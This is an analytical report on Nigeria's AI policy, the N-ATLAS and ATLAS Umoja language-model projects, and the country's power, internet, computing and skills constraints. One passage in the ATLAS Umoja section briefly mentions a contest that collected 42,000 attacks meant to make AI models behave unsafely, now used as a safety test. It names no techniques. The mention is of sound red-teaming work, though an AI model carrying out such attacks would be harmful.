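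| Nigerian AI Bill (HB 2567) | House of Representatives, October 2025 | Set general rules for developing and using AI |
| Copyright Amendment Bill (HB 2559) | House of Representatives, October 2025 | Ban unauthorised commercial AI copies of a performer's voice or image |

The first two would each create a national AI regulator, so at least one of them will have to change or fail. HB 1810 merges four earlier proposals. The full texts aren't public, so it is difficult for companies or citizens to comment on them.

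Early in 2026, a different bill seemed likely to pass first. WeeTracker's *Nigeria Moves To Enforce Strict AI Rules Amid Adoption Challenges* (2026) described the National Digital Economy and E-Governance Bill as one of Africa's first comprehensive AI frameworks. Under the bill, NITDA would sort AI systems by risk and could fine companies up to 10 million naira or a percentage-based amount. Techpoint Africa's *Nigeria eyes passage of AI law to lead regulation push in Africa* reported that lawmakers wanted to pass the bill before the end of March.

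No law was in place by the end of March. Buza and Taha's August survey still lists the bill as under consideration and dates its first reading in both chambers to July 2024. A first reading formally introduces a bill, and debate, committee work, a final vote and the president's signature come later.

It is also doubtful whether the bill would regulate AI at all. TechCabal's *Why Nigeria’s AI future depends on politics, not just policy* (2025) reports that the 2024 text doesn't explicitly mention artificial intelligence and covers topics such as electronic signatures and online government services. Buza and Taha also place it among the bills that don't regulate AI directly. WeeTracker may have seen a later version with AI rules added. Calling the bill Nigeria's AI law would be unwise until parliament publishes a current text.

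Meanwhile, a new code from the Nigerian Communications Commission, the telecommunications regulator, was due to begin in August 2026. Under the code, internet providers would have to notify the regulator before using AI to manage their networks or deal with customers. In July the ministry ordered regulators to leave things as they were on internet platforms and related issues until it had a single national policy. Buza and Taha note that this may delay the code, though the regulator had not announced a postponement when they wrote.

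Nigeria isn't unusual in lacking an AI law, since none of the nine African countries that Buza and Taha compare has a comprehensive one.

### Nigerian critics and the ministry's answer

Timi Olagunju, a Nigerian technology lawyer, gave the fullest criticism in an October 2025 interview with TechCabal. He praises Tijani's advocacy and the work on Nigerian languages but says the projects don't amount to a national effort. "A piecemeal approach can only deliver piecemeal outcomes," he says. He thinks one ministry can't drive AI and that the president should take charge, with a national council to keep the work going after an election. He also complains that parliament has never asked the public which existing laws hold back innovation.

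Others focus on regulation. Ochube (2026), in *Ambition without architecture*, argues that without binding rules AI is bound to do serious and growing harm across Nigerian society. The evidence so far doesn't support so strong a claim, and data protection rules cover some of the risks. But they leave gaps, as the pesticide advice shows.

The ministry hasn't answered these critics point by point. An official who spoke to TechCabal anonymously pointed to the digital economy bill as a sign of parliament's support, which is a weak reply if the bill doesn't mention AI. Tijani comes closer to answering them in his foreword to the impact report, where he argues that a strategy works by giving people a shared direction, so that companies, universities and donors invest with more confidence. He accepts that Nigeria is at an early stage and needs "stronger execution".

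This argument has some merit, since Luminate and the Gates Foundation have funded bodies that fit the strategy and might have been slower to do so without one. But it is almost impossible to test. If every new data centre or training course counts as a sign of momentum, and none of them has to result from the strategy, it is hard to see what would count as failure. Dates, budgets and named people in charge would make the argument testable, but the ministry left these blank in the 2024 draft.

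Olagunju's remedy also has a weakness, because high-level support evidently isn't enough without a law, a budget and a date for the first meeting. The president's cabinet has backed the Trust since February 2025, but 16 months later its planners were still discussing its design in London.

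## What are N-ATLAS and ATLAS Umoja, and how well do they work?

The other two initiatives are about language. N-ATLAS, which the government released in September 2025, is a set of free AI models for Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English. ATLAS Umoja (*umoja* is Swahili for unity) followed ten months later. It is a partnership of five governments, the mobile industry and four technology companies, and aims to support similar work across the continent.

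N-ATLAS handles Nigerian languages much better than the American model it is based on, but large commercial models contain more knowledge. There is little sign so far that many people use N-ATLAS.

### Why AI struggles with Nigerian languages

Language models learn mostly from web text, and Nigerians write far less Yoruba, Hausa or Igbo online than they speak at home. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) uses Wikipedia as a rough measure of how much text each language has online. Nigerian languages have between a tenth and a thousandth as many articles as better-documented languages with as many speakers. Nigerian Pidgin has about 1,600 articles.

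Missing tone marks add to the difficulty. Yoruba uses accents to show pitch, but many people leave them out when they type. Without them, *a o se nkankan* can mean either "we are not doing anything" (*a ò ṣe*) or "we will do something" (*a ó ṣe*). A Yoruba speaker can tell which from the rest of the message, but a model trained on little Yoruba may misinterpret it.

People also switch languages in the middle of a sentence, and models that learned each language separately have difficulty with this. The N-ATLAS licence lists limited handling of mixed speech among the model's known problems, along with accents, children's voices and background noise.

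The last problem is cost. Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, or tokens. It keeps common strings of letters whole and splits rare ones, sometimes into single bytes, the basic units in which computers store text. The Yoruba word *lọ́sẹ̀* ("a week") has four letters, but its dots and accents bring it to 12 bytes, so a tokenizer built from text without such letters could cut it into 12 pieces. The English "week" takes up four bytes and is usually one piece.

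That is the worst case, and averages are a better guide. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, ran the same sentences in different languages through the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-5. Every African language in the study, including Yoruba, Hausa and Igbo, needed more tokens than English, and the median was 1.88 times as many. AI companies charge by the token, so answers that cost 100 dollars in English would cost about 188 dollars in the median language. They would also take longer to produce, and the model could process less of a conversation at once.

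### What the government released

The government announced the project in April 2024, and Tijani unveiled the models in New York during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, as TechCabal reported. Awarri, a Lagos start-up, built them with NCAIR, the government's AI research centre. According to the IET, Silas Adekunle, a robotics engineer and Awarri's co-founder and chief executive, started the initiative.

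The release consists of five models. One reads and writes text, and the other four turn speech into text, one for each language. The text model is adapted from Llama 3 8B, a free model from the American company Meta. It has eight billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The speech models are adapted from OpenAI's Whisper Small (Open Source For You, 2025).

Awarri Technologies' model page, *N-ATLaS-LLM*, lists a training set of about 392 million tokens, with roughly 318,000 examples in English and 200,000 in each of the three Nigerian languages. Awarri translated some examples from existing public collections using Google Translate and OpenAI's models, and people then checked samples. It also generated examples from Nigerian news sites, and contributors across the country supplied data through a platform called Langeasy.

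Officials describe N-ATLAS as open source, but its licence limits the number of users, which open-source licences normally don't. Anyone can download and modify the models, but an organisation needs a commercial licence from Awarri and the ministry to serve more than 1,000 active users in any 30 days. A school could run a homework helper under this cap, but a state government would need a commercial licence to offer one to all its schools. Anyone who renames a modified version must add "Powered by Awarri" to the new name.

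The licence covers the models but not the training data. That is a pity, because recordings and checked text in Igbo would remain useful to other developers long after this version of N-ATLAS is out of date.

### Adapting a model or building one

Developers train a new model from scratch by having it predict the next token in an enormous amount of text. This is the expensive part, and the model learns most of its grammar and facts during it. Fine-tuning adapts an existing model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of examples. Meta trained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, about 38,000 times as many as Awarri added.

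Fine-tuning still gives Nigeria some independence. Meta can't switch off a copy that someone has already downloaded. A hospital in Kano could run N-ATLAS on its own computers and keep its patients' records in the building.

But most of what N-ATLAS learned came from text that Meta chose. Its vocabulary is the same size as Llama 3's, at 128,256 tokens, so it almost certainly still splits Yoruba words into small pieces. A much better N-ATLAS would probably need a better free model to start from, which for now means waiting for a foreign company to release one.

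allAfrica's *South Africa's Vambo Ai Launches Model for African Languages* (2026) reports that the South African start-up Vambo AI trained its model, MORENA, from scratch for 12 African languages, English and French. This let Vambo AI choose all of the training text, but MORENA has only 1.5 billion parameters, less than a fifth as many as N-ATLAS. Adapting Llama for N-ATLAS was a sensible choice on a small budget, but it doesn't fit well with talk of AI sovereignty. Tech.Africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* contrasts ATLAS Umoja's aims with "importing models trained elsewhere", yet ATLAS Umoja builds on the N-ATLAS programme, which imported such a model.

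### Better than Llama

Awarri's own testers gave the text model average scores of 4.21 out of 5 in English, 3.98 in Hausa, 3.87 in Igbo and 2.69 in Yoruba. In Hausa, the model scored 5.00 for usefulness over 140 evaluations but 1.11 for bias and fairness. Awarri doesn't explain either score.

An independent test is more informative. Hugging Face's *How much did N-ATLaS-LLM move the needle?* (2025), a community article on a site where developers share models, compares N-ATLAS with the standard chat version of Llama 3 8B. The testers used a smaller version of AfroBench, a collection of tests that Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, in *AfroBench*, assembled for 64 African languages. These are the average scores out of 100 over all tasks:

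| Language | Llama 3 | N-ATLAS | N-ATLAS with worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yoruba | 24.4 | 38.4 | 47.9 |
| Igbo | 27.7 | 38.7 | 49.3 |
| Hausa | 28.9 | 44.1 | 54.6 |
| English | 54.8 | 62.8 | 72.1 |

In the last column, the testers showed N-ATLAS a few solved questions first.

N-ATLAS did improve, but it probably learned less language than the averages suggest. In the reading test with worked examples, Llama scored exactly 22.9 in Yoruba, Igbo and Hausa, slightly worse than guessing among four options. Identical scores in three languages suggest that it was picking the same option every time. It scored only 27.0 in English, so the test's format seems to have been part of the problem. N-ATLAS may have gained partly by learning to answer in the expected form.

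Translation is a cleaner comparison because there are no options to pick from. Each translation is scored from 0 to 100 by how many short strings of letters it shares with a human translation. The score for English into Hausa rose from 26.0 with Llama to 49.6 with N-ATLAS. It rose from 17.5 to 40.6 for Igbo and from 12.3 to 27.2 for Yoruba. Llama often got stuck repeating a phrase, while N-ATLAS wrote sentences that mostly made sense.

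N-ATLAS can still get the meaning of a sentence wrong. One Yoruba sentence is about someone who emailed a colleague and got very friendly replies. In N-ATLAS's English version, the authorities "confirmed that I am not registered". The article suggests that N-ATLAS is now usable for translating government documents and health information, but this error is a good reason not to use it for either without a human check.

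The tests also have flaws. In one maths problem, a man runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a total of 540 metres. N-ATLAS got this right in Yoruba. In Igbo it calculated as if he ran every day and answered 1,260. In Hausa it answered 180, which the testers treat as a mistake, but 180 is correct for the Hausa version, which leaves out the three sprints and has him run 60 metres three times a week.

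### How it compares with commercial models

The Hugging Face article compares N-ATLAS only with Llama. Afolabi and colleagues include commercial models too. They asked eight models 100 questions about Nigeria's population and health, such as the fertility rate in 2023, in English and four Nigerian languages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models:

| Model | English | Pidgin | Hausa | Igbo | Yoruba |
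|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (OpenAI) | 28 | 26 | 29 | 31 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 28 | 26 | 21 | 25 | 24 |
| Qwen3 235B (Alibaba) | 18 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| Mistral Large 3 (Mistral) | 17 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| N-ATLAS | 15 | 11 | 12 | 6 | 8 |

GPT-5.6 averages 27.0 per cent in the Nigerian languages and N-ATLAS 9.2 per cent. But N-ATLAS does well for its size. It matches Qwen3's average with about a thirtieth of the parameters and beats Mistral Large 3, which is more than 80 times larger. With 100 questions in each language, a gap of two or three points could be chance, but the gap between N-ATLAS and GPT-5.6 is far too large for that.

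The test measures factual knowledge rather than fluency, and every model did badly, even in English. In English, the eight models on average answered only 20 per cent of the questions about Nigeria correctly, compared with about half of the matching questions about Britain and the United States. Letting them answer in English when the question was in a Nigerian language made almost no difference, so the main problem is that they never learned the figures. A government service could get around this by giving the model the official statistics to read, but the model would still need to understand the question and write clearly, which this test doesn't measure well.

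Afolabi and colleagues also found that more fine-tuning data doesn't necessarily improve a model's factual knowledge. Awarri used as many examples for Igbo as for Hausa, and its testers rated N-ATLAS's Igbo well above its Yoruba, but the model scored lowest on facts in Igbo.

The evidence on fluency comes from tests that did not include N-ATLAS. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), native speakers rated 50 translations into each language. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model, scored 4.46 out of 5 for Hausa, and Claude scored 4.19. For Fongbe, spoken mainly in Benin, both scored barely above 1, the lowest possible score.

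Cultural knowledge is weaker. The human scores in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) go up to 8, and the best model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, scored at most 4.9. A light version of Llama 3 8B scored 3.0 when the questions were in English and zero when they were in Igbo. Awarri started from a similar model, so N-ATLAS's fairly readable Igbo is an achievement.

None of these tests covers N-ATLAS's speech models, which may matter more than the text model for people who speak Hausa every day but rarely write it.

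### Who uses it

In August 2026, the text model's Hugging Face page listed 259 downloads in a month, 18 small web applications that use the model and eight modified versions. No commercial hosting service offered the model, although 19 people had asked for one to do so.

A count of 259 downloads is very low for a national model in a country of Nigeria's size, though it can understate use because one download can serve a thousand people and the modified versions are counted separately. Awarri's page lists suitable uses, such as education and government services, but doesn't name any organisation that relies on N-ATLAS. The Hugging Face testers set up a public demonstration and warned that it might pause because of the cost. Even a free model needs a computer powerful enough to run it, which is an obstacle for many Nigerian developers.

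### Does Nigeria need its own model?

The case for using a commercial model for Hausa is already strong. The best ones translate Hausa well, contain more knowledge about Nigeria than N-ATLAS does, and improve without public spending. Awarri used Google's and OpenAI's systems to translate training data. If those translations are good enough to train N-ATLAS, they are probably good enough for many of the jobs it is meant to do.

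A government may still have good reasons to want its own model. It may not want medical or court records on a foreign company's servers. Commercial services also charge in dollars, so a fall in the naira makes every answer more expensive, on top of the cost of the extra tokens. And a company can raise its prices or drop a language that brings in little money.

These are reasons to have a model that Nigerians can run themselves, but it doesn't have to be N-ATLAS. A newer free model might do better if trained on the same data. Public money would probably be best spent on training data, especially recorded speech, and on testing which model works best in each language. Companies are least likely to pay for this in smaller languages such as Tiv or Kanuri, which N-ATLAS doesn't cover.

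After the launch, the mobile operator MTN said it was ready to mobilise resources for African language datasets (TechAfrica News, 2025). If Awarri and the ministry published the data they have already collected, other developers could use it straight away.

### ATLAS Umoja

The GSMA, the trade body for mobile operators, announced ATLAS Umoja in Abuja on 24 July 2026, at the African Telecommunications Union's conference of plenipotentiaries, where member governments set the union's direction. The digital ministries of Nigeria, Benin, Kenya, Namibia and Togo back ATLAS Umoja. The four companies involved are Awarri, the data science platform Zindi, Pawa AI and Mozisha.

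The ministry presents ATLAS Umoja as a continental expansion of N-ATLAS. The GSMA (2026) describes a more modest initiative that will "complement national AI programmes", with partners sharing expertise, datasets and good practice. Its announcement gives no budget or timetable and doesn't promise a particular model.

Much of ATLAS Umoja also predates its name. In Kigali in October 2025, the GSMA (2025) and 14 partners announced a project on African language models, with working groups on data, computing, talent and policy. GSMA's *The African AI Language Models project* now carries a notice that all the project's activities have moved to ATLAS Umoja. ATLAS Umoja therefore grew out of both N-ATLAS and the GSMA project, and TelecomTV's *The African Telecoms Union announced the Abuja Ministerial Declaration* calls it "GSMA-led".

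ATLAS Umoja inherits work from the earlier project, all of which predates the launch. Tech-ish's *GSMA launches Swahili AI reasoning model at MWC 2026* (2026) covers a model presented in Barcelona in March. CommonLingua, an open-source model that supports 61 African languages, followed in April, according to TechAfrica News' *Pleias and GSMA Launch CommonLingua, an Open-Source AI Model* (2026). Zindi also ran a GSMA-backed contest in which people tried to make AI models behave unsafely. Tech.Africa reports that the contest produced 42,000 attacks, which now form a public safety test in eight African languages.

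Funding is the main uncertainty. The Abuja announcement names only two of the 14 partners from Kigali, Awarri and Pawa AI. It omits MTN, Airtel, Orange and Vodacom, which have far more money and customers than the start-ups, though they may still take part through the GSMA, which represents them. The older project's principles leave commercial models "to be researched but not discussed" in its working groups, so it isn't clear who would pay to keep a finished model running.

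The United Nations Development Programme may help with computing. In October 2026, it signed an agreement with the GSMA to improve access to computing for priority AI trials in Africa, including work on African languages, according to Tanner's *GSMA partners with UNDP to boost Africa’s AI ecosystem*.

N-ATLAS's licence will restrict the partners if they want to build on the model directly. Any modified version has to carry the same terms, so Kenya or Togo would need permission from Awarri and the Nigerian ministry to serve more than 1,000 people. The ministry and Awarri could remove this restriction by changing the licence.

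Awarri's method will be harder to use in other countries. It relied partly on machine translation to produce training data, which is reasonable for Hausa. In Fongbe, the best of the three commercial systems scored only 2.2 out of 5, so Benin would need people to write, translate and record most of the material, which would be slow and require funding.

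## Does Nigeria have the electricity, internet, computing and skills that AI needs?

Many Nigerians in cities can already use AI on a phone or laptop, but the country doesn't yet have the electricity, internet, computing and skills needed to spread AI as widely as the IMF paper's high-adoption scenario assumes. Electricity is the weakest of the four, and the other three depend on it.

Critics were already calling Nigeria's AI plans premature in October 2024, while electricity and education were in such poor shape. "There's absolutely no way you focus on weaker problems," the technology minister, Bosun Tijani, replied at a Lagos conference, according to TechCabal's *Nigeria's tech minister Bosun Tijani says AI will transform Nigeria*. AI needs electricity, so power supply is hardly a weaker problem, though Tijani has a point that a country can't wait for a perfect grid before it learns to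 use a new technology.

### Electricity

Someone who uses a chatbot on a phone can charge the phone whenever the power is on, but an office that relies on AI needs power all day, and a data centre needs it day and night. In surveys that Schindler and colleagues cite, 78 per cent of the region's firms have regular power cuts. These cost firms an average of 8.4 per cent of yearly sales, compared with 5.2 per cent worldwide.

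About half of the people in sub-Saharan Africa lack reliable power, and Nigeria's grid supplies very little electricity per person. Its power plants sent out an average of 4,047 megawatts (MW) in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria Power Executive Cites ₦10 Trillion in Government Investment* (2026). Divided among well over 200 million people, that is less than 20 watts each, about enough for two LED bulbs, and it has to supply factories and offices as well as homes.

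The regulator also publishes the share of available capacity that the plants use, which can mislead because it can rise while output falls. It rose from 81 per cent in September to 85 per cent in October because available capacity fell from 5,038 to 4,744 MW. Average output was slightly higher in September, at 4,089 MW (Esiedesa, 2026, *Power plants utilise 81% capacity*).

Monthly averages also don't show how low output falls on the worst days. One evening in late August, output dropped to 1,132 MW and the distribution companies began rationing power (This Day, 2026). On 19 October, output fell 88 per cent, from 3,840 MW at 7 a.m. to 477 MW at 1 p.m. Leadership (2026) reported that only five companies were still generating power.

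In early November, during a heatwave, the power minister, Joseph Tegbe, promised to restore normal supply within 72 hours. The day after the deadline, 20 plants were producing 4,020 MW, more than in the previous week, but Vanguard (2026) found that many customers still had outages. The grid operator blamed a shortage of gas for power plants and low hydroelectric output, according to Daily Trust (2026).

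The government's main achievement is in transmission, the high-voltage network that carries power across the country. Tegbe says the network gained more than 15,000 megavolt-amperes of capacity between 2023 and 2026 (This Day, 2026). A megavolt-ampere of equipment can carry roughly a megawatt, so the addition is more than three times what the plants now produce. The increase in power that can reach customers is smaller, because the same electricity usually passes through several transformers on its way. Better transmission can prevent some failures, but it doesn't increase the supply of gas to power stations.

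Debt is a more basic cause of the problem. The government has raised 1.2 trillion naira, or roughly 800 million dollars, to settle verified debts to the generating companies. Unpaid companies struggle to buy gas, so the money could improve the electricity supply fairly quickly. But the whole bond programme is meant to reach 4 trillion naira, and the rest depends on checking the debts and negotiating with the companies, according to EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s Power Reform Faces Liquidity Test as Grid Output Trails Capacity* (2026).

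According to the IMF paper, 86 per cent of Nigerian firms own or share a generator. The figure doesn't show how many hours they run it, but few would buy one if they trusted the grid. A generator gives a small office the power it needs to use AI, but the office has to pay to run it. A laptop and a router use very little power, so they add almost nothing to the fuel bill if the generator is already running for the lights and fans. The firms worst affected are those that would have to start a generator just to get online.

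### Internet

Slow or expensive internet limits which AI tools people can use. Text chatbots use little data, so they work on an ordinary mobile connection. Sending medical scans, holding long voice conversations or running a company's software on distant computers requires a faster, steadier connection, usually fibre-optic cable.

Africa has about 52 mobile broadband subscriptions for every 100 people, a little over half the world average of 95. Some people have more than one subscription, so the share of Africans with mobile broadband is lower than 52%.

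More than 20 million Nigerians live in places with no telecommunications service, according to Tijani. In August 2026 he told reporters that the government would start building about 3,700 towers for them around October (This Day, 2026). That is about one tower for every 5,400 people. The state has presumably stepped in because a commercial operator might not earn enough from so few customers, many of them poor.

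Even where there is a signal, price is a barrier to getting online. The government has let telecommunications companies raise their prices, in what Tijani calls a "slight adjustment" that the industry had long wanted. With more income, the companies can build more masts, but a student who has to pay more for data will use less of it.

The government's biggest plan to expand internet access is Project BRIDGE, which would lay 90,000 kilometres of fibre, extending the national backbone from 35,000 to 125,000 kilometres. According to the World Bank (2025), it would connect 38,800 public schools, 16,900 health facilities and 3,400 local government offices. A new company will build and run the network. According to a board paper from the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD), the state will own up to 49 per cent of the company and private investors at least 51 per cent.

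| Source of money | Amount | Form |
|---|---|---|
| World Bank | $500 million | Loan on easy terms |
| African Development Bank | $200 million | Loan |
| EBRD | Up to $100 million | Loan |
| European Union | €22 million (about $26 million) | Grant |
| Private investors | $1.1 to 1.2 billion | Investment sought |

Reports give Project BRIDGE's total cost as either 1.6 or 2 billion dollars. The lower figure equals the World Bank's 500 million dollar loan plus the 1.1 billion dollars of private money the project sought, according to TechCabal's *World Bank ties Nigeria’s Project BRIDGE $500m loan to strict milestones*. Adding the later lenders and raising the private share to 1.2 billion gives about 2 billion.

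Private investors therefore have to provide more than half of the money, which is the least certain part of the funding. Tijani said in August that the government had finished raising money and signing contracts, but he didn't name the investors or give their shares. Most of the public money is borrowed, and Nigeria has to repay it whether or not the network makes a profit.

Workers have barely started laying the fibre. In August Tijani expected them to begin "in a few weeks' time". Onukwue (2026), in *Nigeria set to complete $2B fiber optic rollout in 3 years*, reported that he said in September the project would take three years instead of five. The groundbreaking ceremony, in the northern state of Katsina, was not reported until 4 December, in Tanner's *Nigeria starts work on Project BRIDGE fibre network*. No figure for the length laid has appeared, but so soon after the ceremony it must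 be close to zero.

Three years looks very ambitious, and even five would have been quick. The builders would have to lay 30,000 kilometres a year, nearly as much as Nigeria's entire existing backbone. Total Telecom's *African Development Bank approves 200 loan for Nigeria's fibre project BRIDGE* points out that right-of-way costs (the charges for digging along roads and across land), fragmented policy and poor coordination have repeatedly slowed such work in Nigeria.

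A school beside the new backbone cable still needs a link to it, a monthly subscription, computers and electricity. The chatbot trial in Benin City ran into power cuts and internet failures even though the researchers had picked schools with computer labs.

### Computing

Nigerians can use AI without a data centre in Nigeria, because a computer in Europe can answer a question typed in Lagos within seconds. Local computing matters more to organisations that must keep records in the country, services that must respond without delay and researchers who train their own models.

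Nigeria has 25 data centres, compared with 62 in South Africa and 19 in Kenya, according to a chart in the IMF paper. The chart's numbers add up to 213 for sub-Saharan Africa, but the total given in the text for all of Africa is only about 160. The chart's data come from an online directory and the text's figure from a different publication, so one may include small sites that the other leaves out. The ranking of the three countries is probably right, because the gaps between them are large, but Nigeria's 12 per cent share of the region's data centres depends on the directory's count.

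The number of data centres is a poor guide to computing power. Africa has about 5.5 per cent of the world's data centres, while sub-Saharan Africa has less than 1 per cent of the world's data centre capacity, measured by the electricity the sites can use. The region's capacity is about 400 MW across 213 sites, an average of under 2 MW each. If Nigeria's 25 sites were of average size, they would have about 47 MW in total. This is a rough estimate, since sites in Lagos may well be bigger than those in smaller markets.

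Schindler and colleagues don't report how many of the 25 data centres contain AI chips, and neither does NCAIR in its impact report. The number is probably small, because the region's data centres mainly serve phone companies and ordinary cloud computing. Owners can add AI chips to existing data centres, as Cassava and Nvidia plan to do in five countries under a $700 million deal for 12,000 chips. An equal split would give Nigeria 2,400 chips, but the IMF paper doesn't include the actual split.

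### Who promised the 1.85 billion dollars?

NCAIR's figure of 1.85 billion dollars in AI investment commitments is one of the most repeated numbers about Nigerian AI. In a September article that allAfrica republished, Leadership wrongly described the whole amount as AI infrastructure commitments. More than 270 million dollars of it is venture capital for start-ups.

The data centre and cloud projects that NCAIR describes have got this far:

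| Project | Promised | Progress that NCAIR reports |
|---|---|---|
| Kasi Cloud, Lekki (Lagos) | $250 million | Launched, with no figure for the capacity in use |
| MTN Nigeria | $235 million | First phase complete |
| Equinix, Lagos | $22 million | Planned new building |
| BCN and Zadara | No price given | Planned AI cloud service |

MTN has made the clearest progress, finishing the first phase of its centre by July 2025. The centre is mainly for cloud services, and NCAIR mentions AI only as a future use. Equinix announced its building in November 2025 as the first part of a $100 million plan for Africa, so the remaining $78 million may go to other countries.

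Kasi Cloud's data centre is the project most clearly designed for AI. NCAIR calls it Nigeria's first 100 MW AI data centre, but its price of 250 million dollars seems far too low for that capacity. Microsoft and G42 have announced a campus in Kenya that is also meant to have 100 MW, at a price of a billion dollars. At that rate, 250 million dollars would pay for 25 MW. The Kenyan price may include things that Kasi's doesn't, such as the chips, but Kasi's 100 MW is more likely to be the capacity of its finished campus than of what it has built so far.

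The $1.85 billion data centre total can't be used to measure what exists, because more than $1 billion of it has no named investor and the three projects with individual prices mix money spent with money promised. Nigeria is attracting data centres, though, and NCAIR counts seven new ones.

### Skills

AI needs two kinds of skill. A short course can teach a bookkeeper what to ask a chatbot and how to spot a wrong answer, but building or adapting a model takes years of study. Only about 9 per cent of young people in sub-Saharan Africa go on to higher education, compared with about 40 per cent worldwide, and fewer than a quarter of the region's students choose science, technology, engineering or mathematics.

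The government's main programme, Three Million Technical Talent, had trained about 135,000 people by April 2026, roughly two and a half years after it began. That is 4.5 per cent of its target. At that pace it would need more than 50 years to reach three million, though programmes often start slowly.

NCAIR says the programme is "on course" because another 1.8 million participants are "in the pipeline". It doesn't say whether they have applied, enrolled or started a course. Even if they all finished, the total would be about 1.9 million, more than a million short of the target.

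The employment figures are also hard to interpret. The clearest is that more than 3,000 trainees have had paid internships. NCAIR also writes that the programme "linked" over 15,000 graduates to job opportunities. That would be one in nine of those trained, but "linked" may mean only that they were given an introduction. One news article that NCAIR cites for its employment figures has a headline saying that the government "eyes" 15,000 jobs, which sounds like a target rather than a count of people at work.

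NCAIR doesn't cite any independent evaluation. A good one would follow people who finished the course and compare their jobs and pay with those of similar applicants who didn't get a place. If applicants outnumber places, the government could assign places by lottery, as the researchers in Benin City did, and find out at little extra cost whether the training works.

The training programme's outside funding is modest. Airtel's foundation has promised a billion naira, or about 700,000 dollars. NCAIR also lists a 45-million-euro European Union pledge, under the heading "AI Scale-Up Programme", as support for the goal of training three million young people. According to TechAndBiz, 22 million euros of this is for the fibre project, 18 million for digital public services and only 5 million for the training programme. That is less than two euros for each of the three million trainees.

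The wider claim that AI training has reached 700,000 Nigerians includes courses of very different lengths. Microsoft trained half of the total, 350,000 people, in the first stage of a plan to train four million in five years. The longer courses include a six-month programme in Ogun State that paid 100 engineers and developers to study full-time or close to it. The same person can also be counted more than once, because someone who takes a Microsoft course can also join a Data Science Nigeria bootcamp.

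The total also doesn't account for trainees who leave Nigeria. NCAIR gives no figure for how many have since moved abroad, and the IMF paper has no emigration figure for the country. Schindler and colleagues argue that a lack of computing power helps drive African AI specialists away. They cite a United Nations estimate that only 5 per cent of these specialists have reliable access to the computing that research needs. A researcher in a rich country may get the result of a training run in half an hour, while one in Africa may wait up to six days.

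The shortage of chips is a plausible reason for an ambitious researcher to leave Nigeria, but pay and having electricity at home matter too. A researcher in Lagos can rent chips in another country over the internet, so the shortage is partly due to a lack of money.

The ministry doesn't see every departure as a loss. Tijani has said he wants the training programme to make Nigeria a "net exporter of talent". If a programmer in Ibadan works remotely for a company in London, her salary comes to Nigeria and she may later start a business there. If she moves to London, she may send some money home, but a Nigerian hospital or bank that wants to use AI can no longer hire her. The number of people trained doesn't show how many stay in Nigeria and how many leave.

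### Would data centres bring more power or take it from others?

More local computing might keep some researchers in Nigeria, but it would also need more electricity, which could worsen the country's biggest problem. Schindler and colleagues think data centres might instead help solve it.

Investors hesitate to build a power station if they aren't sure anyone will pay for its output. Thousands of poor households are a risky market, but a data centre uses a large, predictable amount of electricity and can sign a contract for many years. With that contract, investors can borrow to build the station, and they may be able to extend the grid to nearby towns. The economists' example is the planned campus in Kenya, which is to draw power directly from geothermal energy.

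The argument is somewhat persuasive in Nigeria, where unpaid bills are a large part of the power industry's problems. The generating companies lack customers that pay in full and on time.

If the data centre draws its power from existing plants, less could be left for other users. A 100 MW campus at full load would use about 2.5 per cent of Nigeria's average grid output, equal to the average share of more than five million people. On the afternoon of 19 October, it would have needed a fifth of the grid's output. If on such a day a distribution company protected the supply to its best customer, homes and small firms would lose even more power.

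Building a private power station doesn't necessarily avoid this. Kenya's campus is to use underground heat that nobody else was using, but a Nigerian one would probably burn gas, and the grid's plants are already short of gas. A data centre that outbid them for it would reduce everyone else's electricity supply. The benefit to the public depends on new gas supply or large solar plants with batteries, not just a new generator.

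Nigeria also subsidises electricity, at a cost of about 0.2 per cent of GDP in 2022. If a data centre paid less for power than it cost to produce, taxpayers would help pay its running costs.

Schindler and colleagues propose that governments consider linking permits for data centres to commitments to extend the grid. For Nigeria, a sensible version would require a large data centre to pay the full cost of its electricity and to show that it had paid for as much new supply as it planned to use, including the fuel, so that it didn't leave less electricity for everyone else. Such conditions might send some investors to Kenya or South Africa. The loss would be real but smaller than it seems, because a data centre employs few people once it is built, and most Nigerians can use AI that runs in another country.

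## How does Nigeria compare with other African countries on other measures?

Nigeria ranks first in Africa on the Global Index on Responsible AI and fifth on the Government AI Readiness Index. Both indices are weighted heavily towards published policies, which Nigeria has. But seventeen African countries rank ahead of it on Microsoft's estimates of how many people use AI, which are based on people opening a chatbot.

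| Country | Responsible AI, 2026 (rank of 135) | Government readiness, 2025 (rank of 195) | Working-age people using AI, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 38 | 70 | 10.1% (probably a regional average) |
| South Africa | 77 | 65 | 23.1% |
| Kenya | – | 68 | 8.7% |
| Mauritius | – | 67 | – |
| Rwanda | – | 74 | 7.2% |
| Egypt | – | 52 | 14.8% |

A dash means that the source, either news coverage of the responsible-AI index or Microsoft's own table, gives no figure. The IMF's AI Preparedness Index has no column because Schindler and colleagues don't print national scores. They do give examples of countries with good preparedness, which include all of the five sub-Saharan countries in the table except Nigeria.

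### Government readiness: strong on paper

The readiness ranks come from Iida, Rahim and colleagues (2026) at Oxford Insights, who measure how far a government can harness AI to benefit the public. They use 69 indicators grouped into six pillars, each scored out of 100. The last column below is a plain average of the six pillar scores, a measure Oxford Insights doesn't use.

| Country | Policy capacity | Governance | AI infrastructure | Public-sector adoption | Development and diffusion | Resilience | Plain average |
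|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 80.5 | 78.1 | 39.1 | 47.5 | 39.5 | 42.7 | 54.6 |
| South Africa | 43.0 | 76.6 | 60.1 | 64.9 | 37.3 | 40.8 | 53.8 |
| Kenya | 69.0 | 70.6 | 39.2 | 62.1 | 35.5 | 70.7 | 57.9 |
| Mauritius | 65.5 | 72.5 | 48.7 | 65.6 | 38.5 | 36.8 | 54.6 |
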